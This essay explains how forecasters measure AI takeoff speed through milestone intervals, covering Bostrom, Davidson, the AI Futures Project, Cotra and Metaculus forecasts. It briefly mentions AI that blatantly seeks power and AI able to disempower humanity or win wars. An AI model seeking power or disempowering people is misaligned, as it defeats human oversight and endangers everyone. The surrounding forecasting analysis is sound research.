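# Measuring AI takeoff speed by how fast capability milestones are reached

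## What takeoff speed means and why forecasters need a proxy for it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how fast that happens, usually stated as a length of time. It differs from AI timelines, which concern when AI first reaches human level. A forecaster can expect human-level AI in 2060 and then a one-week takeoff, or human-level AI next year and then a thirty-year takeoff.

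The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measured takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches a human adult in general intellectual ability to the point when it reaches "strong superintelligence", which he described as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in Barnett 2020, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists two landmarks in between. The first is the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The second is the level at which a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation.

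Bostrom then sorted takeoffs into three classes by clock time:

- **Slow:** decades or centuries. Governments can try out policies, train new experts and negotiate treaties.
- **Moderate:** months or years. People can respond with the institutions they already have, but they have little time to build new ones.
- **Fast:** minutes, hours or days. Nobody has time to deliberate, and the outcome depends on what people prepared beforehand.

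A three-week takeoff fits none of these classes, but they are only rough. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, and his argument for this is among the most controversial in the book. The reading-group guide reconstructs it in ten steps, and the guide's author did not think the argument held.

### Why the length matters

The length of a takeoff is the time that governments, companies and safety researchers have to notice what is happening and respond. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains in its textbook that if researchers discover a fault in their safety methods during a slow takeoff, they can correct it before AI becomes much more powerful, and institutions have time to coordinate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a fast takeoff, in which questions such as what rights digital beings should have, or who gets newly valuable resources in space, would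 arrive much faster than human institutions can handle them. There would be no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models how much delaying superintelligence is worth to people now alive. In the model, waiting has value only because safety work done in that time reduces the risk of catastrophe, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Under most settings, the best delay was a few years or less. An early launch was favoured both when safety progress was very fast, because the risk soon fell far enough, and when it was very slow, because waiting reduced it so little.

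*Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019), a post on an AI alignment forum, takes that idea further by proposing to drop clock time altogether. If engineers reached human-level AI by simulating people who kept their human values and ran much faster than the rest of us, humanity might keep full control of a takeoff that lasted only a few days. The post would therefore measure takeoff by how much useful alignment work humanity can do between the two end points, and it offers the number of AI safety papers as a half-serious example. A commenter replied that nobody knows how much work alignment needs, and that output can surge in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War. Clock time is a cruder measure of humanity's chance to react, but it has a stable unit, which the post's proposal lacks.

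### Why nobody can ask the question directly

The end points of takeoff, human-level AI and superintelligence, are hard to define. AI may well pass people at some tasks long before others, so there may be no particular day on which it reaches "human level". For this reason, according to Barnett's summary, the researcher Tobias Baumann wanted a definition of takeoff without such thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do about all cognitive tasks as well as people) and superintelligence "very slippery" terms. She thinks it is hard to state how far above human level a superintelligence must be without naming feats that it should manage in the real world. Bostrom (2026) declines to define either term precisely, and adds that superintelligence may have no single moment of launch.

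Bostrom's book does contain a formula for the speed of takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If optimisation power rises while recalcitrance stays flat, intelligence grows faster. But none of the three quantities has a unit, so forecasters cannot use the formula to calculate how many months a takeoff would take.

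Tom Davidson ran into the same difficulty in his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He knew of no very principled way to fix the start and the end, so he measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. He called the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but thought that a single success such as automated driving might meet a 5% threshold, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. His median estimate was about three years. Davidson's takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, and he separately guessed that Bostrom's would take less than a year. Forecasts of "three years" and "under a year" may therefore be compatible, because they may cover different periods.

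Barnett compiled his list of definitions because when he asked people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff what they meant, they often meant something he had not expected. The main definitions differ both in what they measure and in where they set the boundary between slow and fast.

| Whose definition | What it measures | What counts as the fast or hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist ("foom") | Whether one AI outruns the rest of the world | A single system quickly becomes too capable for the world to control |
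| Nick Bostrom | Clock time from human level to strong superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Matthew Barnett ("continuous takeoff") | Departure from past trends | AI jumps well above what past progress would suggest |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | How abruptly world output speeds up | Output doubles in one year before any complete four-year doubling |
| Tobias Baumann | The share of economic activity due to autonomous AI | The share climbs quickly, by the calendar or relative to economic or social change |
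| Eric Drexler, engineer | Whether ability arrives in one system or in many services | One system does everything before specialised systems do the separate tasks better |

Barnett lists several more, including "no takeoff", his name for the view that AI will never push economic growth to very high rates. The economist Robin Hanson's view shows how confusing these labels can be. He opposed Yudkowsky's scenario because he expected no single project to pull far ahead of the others, so his view is called "slow" takeoff. Yet he has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months.

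Using "slow" to mean "smooth" causes a similar confusion. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, points out that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next from early on, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Raemon worries that policymakers will hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that they have longer to act.

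I think the worry is fair, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates why.

That essay, from the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, equates a slow takeoff with a gradual exponential curve. It predicts that such a takeoff would give people time to prepare, test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board. Those benefits depend on the warning that a smooth curve provides, but a smooth curve can still be steep enough to leave only months to act on the warning.

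The meanings of "fast" and "slow" have also changed. In Cotra's account of the present debate, the "fast" view is that AI research will automate itself and produce vastly superhuman AI within months, while the "slow" view is that automated science will remake the world within years. Going by duration alone, Bostrom would have called both takeoffs moderate.

Even with perfect definitions, forecasters would have no past takeoffs to average. The closest parallels Bostrom could find were the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Both took at least decades, and the agricultural revolution took centuries or millennia.

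### Milestones as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, and it is useful to the extent that the two move together. Forecasters build their proxy for takeoff speed from capability milestones, which are defined levels of AI ability whose first achievement someone could in principle date. "Human-level AI" is too vague to date well. Observers could more easily date "AI that fully automates software engineering" by checking whether any engineering work still needs a person, though they may argue over the exact month.

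*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to slow AI development, takes its start and end points for takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: AI that fully automates software engineering, and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The paper sets capability at 0 for the start and 1 for the end, and treats any level in between as a further milestone. The AI Futures Project estimates that going from start to end would take 1.5 years "at full speed", which here means that a lab divides its computing power as usual and faces no regulation. Government intervention could therefore make the same takeoff longer.

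Milestones of this kind track capability takeoff, which is how fast AI abilities grow. Impact takeoff is how fast their effects on the world grow, and it can lag far behind. Davidson draws this distinction with the word "readily". AI can readily automate a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised doing so. AI could therefore pass the 20% milestone before firms had automated close to 20% of their work. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth instead, but recognised that AI abilities might grow explosively while economic growth barely changed.

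A gap between AI's capabilities and its effects on the world also affects who can see a takeoff happening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a scenario in which abilities rise quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly through the economy. Outsiders would then learn little about the gains until companies decided to deploy them. Cotra traces much of today's disagreement about AI risk to the same gap. She suspects that many people who worry little about the risk expect AGI soon but expect it to change the world very slowly. She prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Her measure is how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year will bring once AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields. Two people could agree on the date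 of every capability milestone and still give very different estimates of that number.

### Interval, pace and acceleration

"The pace of milestones" can refer to three quantities, and arguments about takeoff often slide from one to another.

The milestone interval is the calendar time between AI first reaching one milestone and first reaching a later one. If the milestones are human-level AI and superintelligence, or reasonable substitutes for them, the interval is by definition the length of the takeoff. Nobody can observe that interval until the takeoff is over, so forecasters have to ask people for an estimate or calculate one from a model.

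Milestone pace is the rate at which AI is passing milestones now, and acceleration is the change in that rate. Observers can measure both, at least roughly, but they need further assumptions to estimate how long a takeoff would last.

A made-up example illustrates how much those assumptions matter. Suppose that AI passes four milestones a year, both now and when the takeoff begins, and that twelve more of similar size separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If the pace stays at four a year, the takeoff lasts three years. If the pace doubles every year, the takeoff lasts about 1.6 years. If each step is harder than the last and the pace halves every year, AI passes fewer than six of the twelve and never reaches superintelligence. The figure of twelve is itself a guess, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of a step in mathematics with one in persuasion or engineering.

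Forecasters often make this kind of inference. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he came to expect AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his mind partly because of AI's rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, and what he thought it implied for AI research. Patel observed the pace of milestones, but his conclusion depends on a forecast that automated AI research will squeeze a great deal of progress into a single year. His inference requires success in checkable fields to carry over to AI research, and success in AI research to carry over to everything else.

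Others besides Patel also changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasts revised after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November on how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Many of these revisions concern timelines. Evidence of acceleration bears on timelines fairly directly, because faster progress beforehand brings the start of the takeoff closer. The acceleration shortens the takeoff itself only if whatever is driving it keeps working once AI has passed human level.

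## How the choice of milestones and clock sets the measured speed

A forecaster estimating the length of a takeoff has to choose where to start counting, where to stop and what units to use. Each choice can change the estimate, even if the forecaster expects the same future.

### Distance divided by speed

If AI first reaches milestone A on date t(A) and a later milestone B on date t(B), the milestone interval is

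T = t(B) − t(A)

To see what determines T, picture AI capability as a single quantity that rises over time, and the milestones as two thresholds that it crosses on the way up. The time between the crossings depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how fast capability rises between them:

T = (level of B − level of A) / average speed between A and B

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used this relation to estimate takeoff. His scale was effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. In a worked example from the full version of his study, *Takeoff speeds report*, training AGI takes a million times as much effective compute as training some weaker AI. If the effective compute of the largest training runs triples each year, developers cross that gap in about 13 years.

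The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one score. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. To see the effect of the thresholds, suppose that a takeoff starts at a hypothetical score of 180 and ends at 195. The takeoff lasts one year if the score keeps growing by 15 points a year, or six months if growth doubles to 30 points a year once the score reaches 180.

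If the start moves back to 165 and nothing else changes, the takeoff lasts two years at the steady pace. If the pace doubles at 180, AI takes a year to get from 165 to 180 and six months to get from 180 to 195, so the takeoff lasts eighteen months. The same doubling that halved the interval with the later start shortens this one by only a quarter. An early start point hides acceleration because it averages the slow progress before the speed-up with the fast progress after it.

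Errors in the start point also change the measured length more than errors in the end point. Placing the start five points too low, at 175, adds four months to the six-month takeoff, because AI covers those points at the earlier, slower pace. Placing the end five points too high, at 200, adds only two months. As long as progress keeps accelerating, the definition of AGI therefore affects the measured length more than the definition of superintelligence does. If progress slows near the end, the definition of superintelligence can matter more.

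In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind. This leaves a longer gap between "AGI" and radical superintelligence, so they seem to expect a slower takeoff than they would under a stricter definition.

### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson starts the clock when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops it at 100%. He weights each task by the share of all 2020 earnings that people received for doing it. To automate a task, AI has to be good enough at it and run in enough copies to replace everyone who does it. An AI that can perform half of all tasks could replace almost nobody if the world had only enough computing power to run one copy.

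AI at the 20% threshold could add about $10 trillion a year if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. World output was about $100 trillion a year, roughly half of which paid for human labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.

Davidson started below human level because he thought the more important disagreement was about how long AI would take to go from subhuman but hugely valuable to matching people. He also thought a fast takeoff would most likely originate in that period. He believed that by his end point, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it "wanted to". A count that begins at human level could therefore leave out most of the time in which people can still respond.

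The drawback of starting the clock early is the averaging described above, which appears in Davidson's results. For the same simulated futures, his model gave a median of 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy but 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research alone. Research tasks may be easier to automate than the rest, in which case AI reaches 20% of them earlier, when it is still doing little to speed up its own development. It may already have automated most of AI research by the time it reaches 20% of tasks in the general economy.

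The full report lists other pairs of milestones. One starts when AI doubles humanity's cognitive output and ends when AI multiplies it by ten. Another runs from AI that blatantly seeks power to AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with ours. A government would probably learn more from the second interval than from any percentage of tasks, but Davidson had no straightforward way to forecast it because he could not say how much effective compute either kind of AI would need.

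### Milestones inside AI research

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, popularised a different set of milestones. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines these milestones, most of which concern AI research because Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI's work on better AI to drive the takeoff. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, revised the set eight months later in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

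| Level | *AI 2027* (April 2025) | *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Superhuman Coder (SC): does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many SCs as it has human researchers. | Automated Coder (AC): in a present-day project, ACs without human coders are as productive as human coders without AI, using 5% of the project's computing power. |
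| All of AI research | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): does the job of the best human AI researcher, with the same 30x speed and 30x numbers. | SAR: chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as skilled as the project's best, using 1% of its computing power. It must also qualify as an AC. |
| Far beyond people at AI research | Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR): is ahead of the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, with the same 30x requirements. | SIAR: has the same "twice the gap" lead, but without the 30x requirements. |
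| Expert level at nearly everything | No milestone | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of present-day remote jobs in the US. |
| Far beyond people at nearly everything | Artificial superintelligence (ASI): is ahead of the best professional by twice the gap between the best and the median, at every cognitive task. | ASI: could do the work in the TED-AI test with that same "twice the gap" lead over the best human. |

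The 30x speed in the SC definition refers to how long tasks take, so the AI need not think or write 30 times as fast as a person. An SC also doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected elite human scientists to keep making those decisions while large teams of AI agents carried them out.

In a survey of eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the median answers implied that the best researchers' choice of experiments led to progress about 3.25 times as fast as the median researchers' choices. Going "twice the gap" beyond the best researcher means multiplying by 3.25 twice, and Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded the result to ten. A SIAR would therefore be about ten times as good as the best human at getting progress out of experiments.

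The 2025 model measures the gap in standard deviations, based on how rare a given skill level would be among unlimited researchers drawn from the same population. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is nine above the median. For ASI, the AI Futures Project defines the "median professional" as the person who would be at the median if everyone who took the SATs, the American college entrance tests, had trained for the job. This keeps the threshold from depending on how many people a profession attracts and how good they are.

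The revision moved the start of the takeoff from SC to AC, which is less demanding mainly because an AC does not have to be as fast or as cheap. AI should therefore reach AC earlier, and the interval from AC to ASI should be longer than the one from SC to ASI in the same future. When the group compared its old and new forecasts, it measured both from SC.

Its labels can still confuse an outsider because its August 2026 charts use "AGI" for TED-AI. A takeoff from AC to TED-AI therefore ends where a takeoff from "AGI" to ASI begins, so a forecast of one cannot contradict a forecast of the other.

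### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines milestones by imagining what would happen to a sector of the economy if everyone in it had to stop working. Farming output would fall by 100% because, although tractors and harvesters make farmers far more productive, they still need people to operate them.

AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when removing all the people would no longer stop production entirely, though output might still collapse. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing all the people would, though people may still be much better at some important tasks. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise productivity. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a computer wins more games per dollar playing alone than with human help.

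Cotra gets six milestones by applying the three levels to both AI research and AI production, meaning everything needed to make and run AI systems, from power plants to chip factories and the machines inside them. She expected AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, and would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that it already had. Parity might take another couple of years. AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she thought this would bring supremacy within one more year.

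On these guesses, AI research takes about three years to go from adequacy to supremacy, but a year or less to go from parity to supremacy. Cotra could truthfully give either figure as the length of the takeoff.

She describes how AI could reach the production milestone but gives no separate intervals for it in her text. AIs that had passed through the research stages could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so progress would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control. She thinks supremacy in production would also mean supremacy in almost any contest with a measurable physical result, including war.

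In Cotra's scheme, an AC would be roughly an AI at parity in coding alone. She earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. She places this somewhat beyond parity and admits that the 25% is arbitrary. She also warns that when people think powerful AI is only a few years off, changing the definition can double or triple their median forecast.

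### What makes a milestone usable

Measuring the time between two milestones requires a date for each, so observers must be able to tell when AI has passed them. "AGI" doesn't meet this requirement. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people "at most economically valuable work". Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, was among those who disagreed. Anyone who measures takeoff from AGI would first have to settle that disagreement.

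A sharper definition does not always make a milestone easier to date. Cotra thinks adequacy in AI research will be hard to date because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it.

AC has a similar problem. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company faces this choice. Even if one did, either option would badly damage it until AI was far past the milestone, so nobody could settle a dispute by watching what happened. One of the forecasters conceded the weakness but said every alternative they had considered seemed worse.

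Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its spending on salaries. Accountants could date when AI spending overtakes salaries, but a change in the price of AI would shift that date even if AI's abilities stayed the same.

The forecasters have also disagreed about how long a time horizon AC requires. For some time they located AC on this scale, which measures the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In the same discussion, Lifland explained that he put the requirement at 125 years with an 80% success rate, while Kokotajlo thought one year at that rate would be enough. Switching between the two figures moved the predicted date by only 14 months, because time horizons grow very quickly by that point in their model. If growth were slower, the same disagreement would move the date much more.

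By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to judge when AC is reached by how much AI speeds up a company's programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's median estimate of the speed-up at AC was 20x.

Milestones also need to come in a fixed order, or the interval between them may be negative. Some definitions guarantee the order. An SC cannot arrive after a SAR, because coding is part of AI research. But the definitions don't require SIAR to come before TED-AI. An AI could be far better than any human at AI research while still failing at other professions, or it could match experts in every profession before pulling far ahead in AI research.

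Finally, the measure works only if AI reaches the two milestones at different times. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR. People are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and an AI that has learned to code at that level may have learned most of what a researcher needs. If the first SC is also a SAR, T is zero because the two milestones marked the same level of capability, not because progress had become infinitely fast.

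Human-level AI may have a related problem as a milestone. Baumann argues in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* that AI will probably continue to have very different strengths and weaknesses from ours. If so, by the time AI catches up at its weakest task, and so matches people at every intellectual task, it will be far ahead of them at most tasks. "Human-level AI" would then mark the end of the transition, and the interval from there to superintelligence could be very short even if AI had improved at a constant rate throughout.

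Baumann would instead measure how long autonomous AI takes to go from 10% of the world economy to 90%. He also suggests comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% to show acceleration. The same comparison works on the index, where going from 165 to 180 takes twelve months and going from 180 to 195 takes six. But the two stretches have to be equal in size, and nobody knows whether the step from SC to SAR is as large, in any general sense, as the step from SAR to SIAR.

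Doublings of world output avoid that difficulty because each is the same proportional increase. Christiano's definition of takeoff compares successive doublings, so it needs no threshold for human-level AI. *Takeoff speeds report* expresses this comparison as a ratio of doubling times. If output doubles in eight years and then again in two, the ratio is four, which Davidson counts as fast. In the data he used, each of the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 was two to three times as fast as the one before. He found such ratios less arbitrary than start and end points, but harder to think about.

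### Clocks other than the calendar

A calendar gives every month the same weight, however much happens in it. Any other clock gives more weight to busier periods:

interval on the new clock = calendar years × average number of new units per calendar year

Baumann's "economic time" measures time by economic growth. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, so one economic year is about 3.5% growth. If output quadrupled during a two-year takeoff, the takeoff would last 40 economic years. His "political time" measures change in the relative power of people, institutions and values, and its unit is the amount of change in an average present-day year. He finds it plausible that a takeoff would be quite fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time.

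Economic time stops when the economy stagnates and runs backwards when it shrinks, even though a collapse might bring a great deal of political change. The unit of political time is a year's worth of change in power, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

Economic time can also overstate how long people have to react. Baumann doubted calendar time as a measure because the world might be moving 20 times faster by then, for instance through computer emulations of human brains or radical biological enhancement. In that case, decision-makers might think faster too. But if AI does the extra work and people don't speed up, a takeoff that lasts 40 economic years and two calendar years still gives a parliament only two annual budgets in which to respond.

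*Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes a clock based on the work needed to align AI, which would come closer to measuring what safety researchers want to know. The clock's rate would depend heavily on AI itself. If AIs could do reliable safety research, many years' worth might be done in a few months, but if people had to check every result, the clock might run hardly faster than it does today.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a similar clock as an intermediate step. They estimate how many years a gap would take with human-only research, then convert that to calendar time by accounting for AI's help. They estimate the gap from SC to SAR at about four human-only years if the first SC is not already a SAR. Their overall median for this gap is about four calendar months.

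Calendar forecasts between the same milestones may still rest on different conditions. The *AI 2027* forecast assumes no growth in the computing power used for training, whereas the AI Futures Project's later model lets it grow. Since August 2026 the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Before then, its members had not settled whether their dates allowed for government action to slow AI down, and some had explicitly left it out.

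## What crowds and experts forecast when asked for the interval

The most direct way to estimate the milestone interval is to ask people to forecast it. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and revise them at any time, has collected answers to two such questions for years. Each participant spreads probability over the possible answers, and the site combines all the entries into one community forecast.

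Barnett (2020), who also compiled the list of takeoff definitions, opened the older question, on how many months will separate weak AGI from the first superintelligent oracle (an AI that only answers questions). A user called casens (2021) later added a question on the months between weak AGI and superintelligent AI of any kind.

Both intervals begin at "weak AGI", which Metaculus defines by a handful of tests that a typical college graduate could pass. One ends at superintelligent AI, which is better than people at practically everything, and the other at an oracle, which is better than people at answering questions. Forecasters can choose any interval from about a day to 50 years for superintelligent AI, or to 30 years for the oracle. Longer waits go into an open-ended category, which is also the natural place to put "never".

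The median for superintelligent AI was 48 months on Metaculus in the early autumn of 2024. It has since fallen, with one small reversal:

| Date | Forecasters | Lower quartile (months) | Median (months) | Upper quartile (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12.1 | 42.2 | 141.6 |
| Mid-2025 | 320 | 8.2 | 29.9 | 120 |
| October 2025 | 332 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 |
| Second half of 2026 | 357 | 8.5 | 28.1 | 117 |

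The first row comes from casens's question, and the second from a later copy of it on Metaculus. The third comes from the related forecasts listed beside Anthony's (2020) question on when weak AGI will arrive, and the last from Metaculus in 2026.

The median fell by a third in about two years, but forecasters still put a quarter of the probability on less than nine months and another quarter on nearly ten years or more. With a range this wide, the rise from 30 to 33 months and the fall back to 28 mean little, especially since new people joined in between.

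The oracle forecasts are shorter. The median was 19.7 months in December 2024, when 231 people had answered Barnett's question, and 19.1 months on Metaculus in early 2025. By October 2025 it had risen to 22.4 months, with 240 forecasters and quartiles of 5 and 159 months.

### Do the forecasts contradict each other?

*Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, a 2022 entry in a Metaculus essay contest, compared these questions with others on the site. At the time, the two median forecasts for the interval were 13.5 and 7.15 months. Both meet the essay's definition of a fast takeoff, which is anything under two years.

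But Metaculus also had separate questions on the dates of weak AGI and of a stronger form of AGI. Their medians were 2042 and 2057, 15 years apart. The author thought this gap was inconsistent with forecasters expecting superintelligence about a year after weak AGI, since superintelligence is harder to achieve than the stronger AGI.

The comparison relies on subtracting one median from another, which does not give the median interval. Suppose that there are three equally likely worlds:

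| World | Milestone A | Milestone B | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2037 | 9 years |
| 2 | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| 3 | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2030** | **2037** | **1 year** |

The median dates for A and B are seven years apart, but the median interval between them is one year. The median date for A comes from world 2 and the median date for B comes from world 1, so the difference between them is an interval that occurs in neither world. The mean interval, however, equals the difference between the mean dates, which is three years and eight months.

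A forecaster could have agreed with the Metaculus medians of 2022 without contradiction by believing in something like these five equally likely worlds:

| World | Weak AGI | Stronger AGI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2057 | 27 years |
| 2 | 2035 | 2060 | 25 years |
| 3 | 2042 | 2043 | 1 year |
| 4 | 2055 | 2056 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2080 | 2081 | 1 year |

The medians are 2042, 2057 and one year. To match the short forecasts for superintelligence as well, superintelligence would have to arrive at almost the same time as the stronger AGI in worlds 3 to 5.

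That set of beliefs is odd but defensible. An AI that passes the weak AGI tests early may have done so by being good at tests, and may still be far from fully general. If no AI passes them until 2055, the first to do so may already be close to fully general.

In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecasts were October 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for stronger AGI, 68 months apart. The median forecast for the interval from weak AGI to superintelligence was 33 months. In the latest forecasts, the dates are September 2027 and November 2030, 38 months apart, and the median interval to superintelligence is 28 months. The stronger AGI date moved earlier by more than two and a half years, while the interval to superintelligence shortened by less than five months.

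Forecasters now give weak AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029, and the stronger AGI a 50% chance by 8 November 2030. A joint forecast that matches these figures must therefore give at least a 25% chance that weak AGI will have arrived by the later date and the stronger AGI will not. This is easily compatible with a forecast that gives superintelligence a 50% chance of taking more than 28 months.

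So the essay's charge fails logically, but the doubt it raises about whether any one person held all these views is justified. As the essay mentions, a community forecast can combine opinions that no single participant would accept together. About 1,800 people have forecast the date of weak AGI, but only 357 have forecast the interval to superintelligence.

The oracle question is a better example of inconsistency. A superintelligent AI could presumably answer questions, so an oracle should not take longer to arrive than a superintelligent AI. Yet in October 2025 the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 months for superintelligent AI. If every superintelligent AI counts as an oracle, no consistent joint forecast could produce these quartiles, although one could produce a difference between medians.

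The essay's author also looked at economic forecasts, which seemed to imply much slower change:

- World output would first exceed every previous year's by 30% in 2098.
- Average growth over ten years would pass 6% in 2081 and 10% in 2131.
- Large-scale automation would arrive in 2224.

These are again medians for separate dates, and none of the questions mentioned AI. Forecasters may have answered them by extending past economic trends. On a question that did mention AI, forecasters gave a 70% chance that world output would grow by more than 30% in some year within 15 years of transformative AI. That growth could come in the first year or the fifteenth.

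By October 2025, Metaculus had asked forecasters directly how long after AGI world output would first be 25% above every previous year's. The median forecast was about 3.4 years. Only 65 people had answered, and the lower quartile was minus 1.6 years, meaning that the economic jump would come 1.6 years before AGI.

### Forecasts that depend on the first milestone

A forecast of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence applies only if weak AGI arrives. Someone who thinks weak AGI is unlikely can still expect a six-month takeoff if it does arrive. The forecast also averages over all the dates when weak AGI might arrive, so it can change just because some of those dates have passed.

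In the three-world example, suppose that 2028 ends without milestone A. That rules out world 1, and the mean interval drops from three years and eight months to one year, although nobody has learned anything about how AI develops after A. If A does arrive in 2028, we must be in world 1, where the interval is nine years. A government that had prepared for the median interval of one year would then have planned for an interval eight years too short.

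Survey designers also have to decide how to treat people who think a milestone may never be reached. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a two-step question from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The survey asked for the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming that happened. AGI here means a commercial system that does better than 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost.

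The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would ever arrive, and a median year of 2050 if it did. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it never arrives. With that included, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in the year by which it has arrived in 62.5% of the futures where it ever does, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Assuming AGI arrives, the median expert put the 75% point at 2065, so the overall median is somewhere in the late 2050s.

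The open-ended category raises the same problem for the Metaculus intervals. In November 2024 forecasters gave a 10.7% probability to a gap of more than 50 years between weak AGI and superintelligence. By mid-2025 this had risen to 12.1%, even though the median had fallen by a year. Forecasters had shifted probability toward short takeoffs and, slightly, toward takeoffs that would last more than 50 years or never finish.

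Counting only takeoffs that finish within 50 years lowers the mid-2025 median from 30 months to roughly 22. Calculating a mean requires deciding what the top category stands for, and the mean is infinite if even a small part of that category means "never".

### A starting line that depends on a video game

All these intervals start at weak AGI, so their meaning depends on its definition. The requirements include:

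- **Conversation:** passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition for chatbots.
- **Mathematics:** scoring as well as the top quarter of students on the maths sections of the SAT, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **Atari:** learning the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and exploring all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

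To count as weak AGI, a single system has to do all the required tasks, and The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that it must also be able to explain how it works. The site reported that the median forecast for weak AGI was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and then to January 2026 within about a year.

In February 2026, Blockchain News covered a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick that said the Atari game was the only requirement left. An earlier blog post, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, had made the same complaint. Its author thought AI had met the spirit of the definition back in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing system Agent57 appeared.

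The Metaculus question on weak AGI was still open in the latest forecasts. Around June 2026 its median was June 2028, and it later moved to September 2027. Forecasters thus expected to wait another year or more for weak AGI, even though AI was already far past the level of mathematics the question requires. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems.

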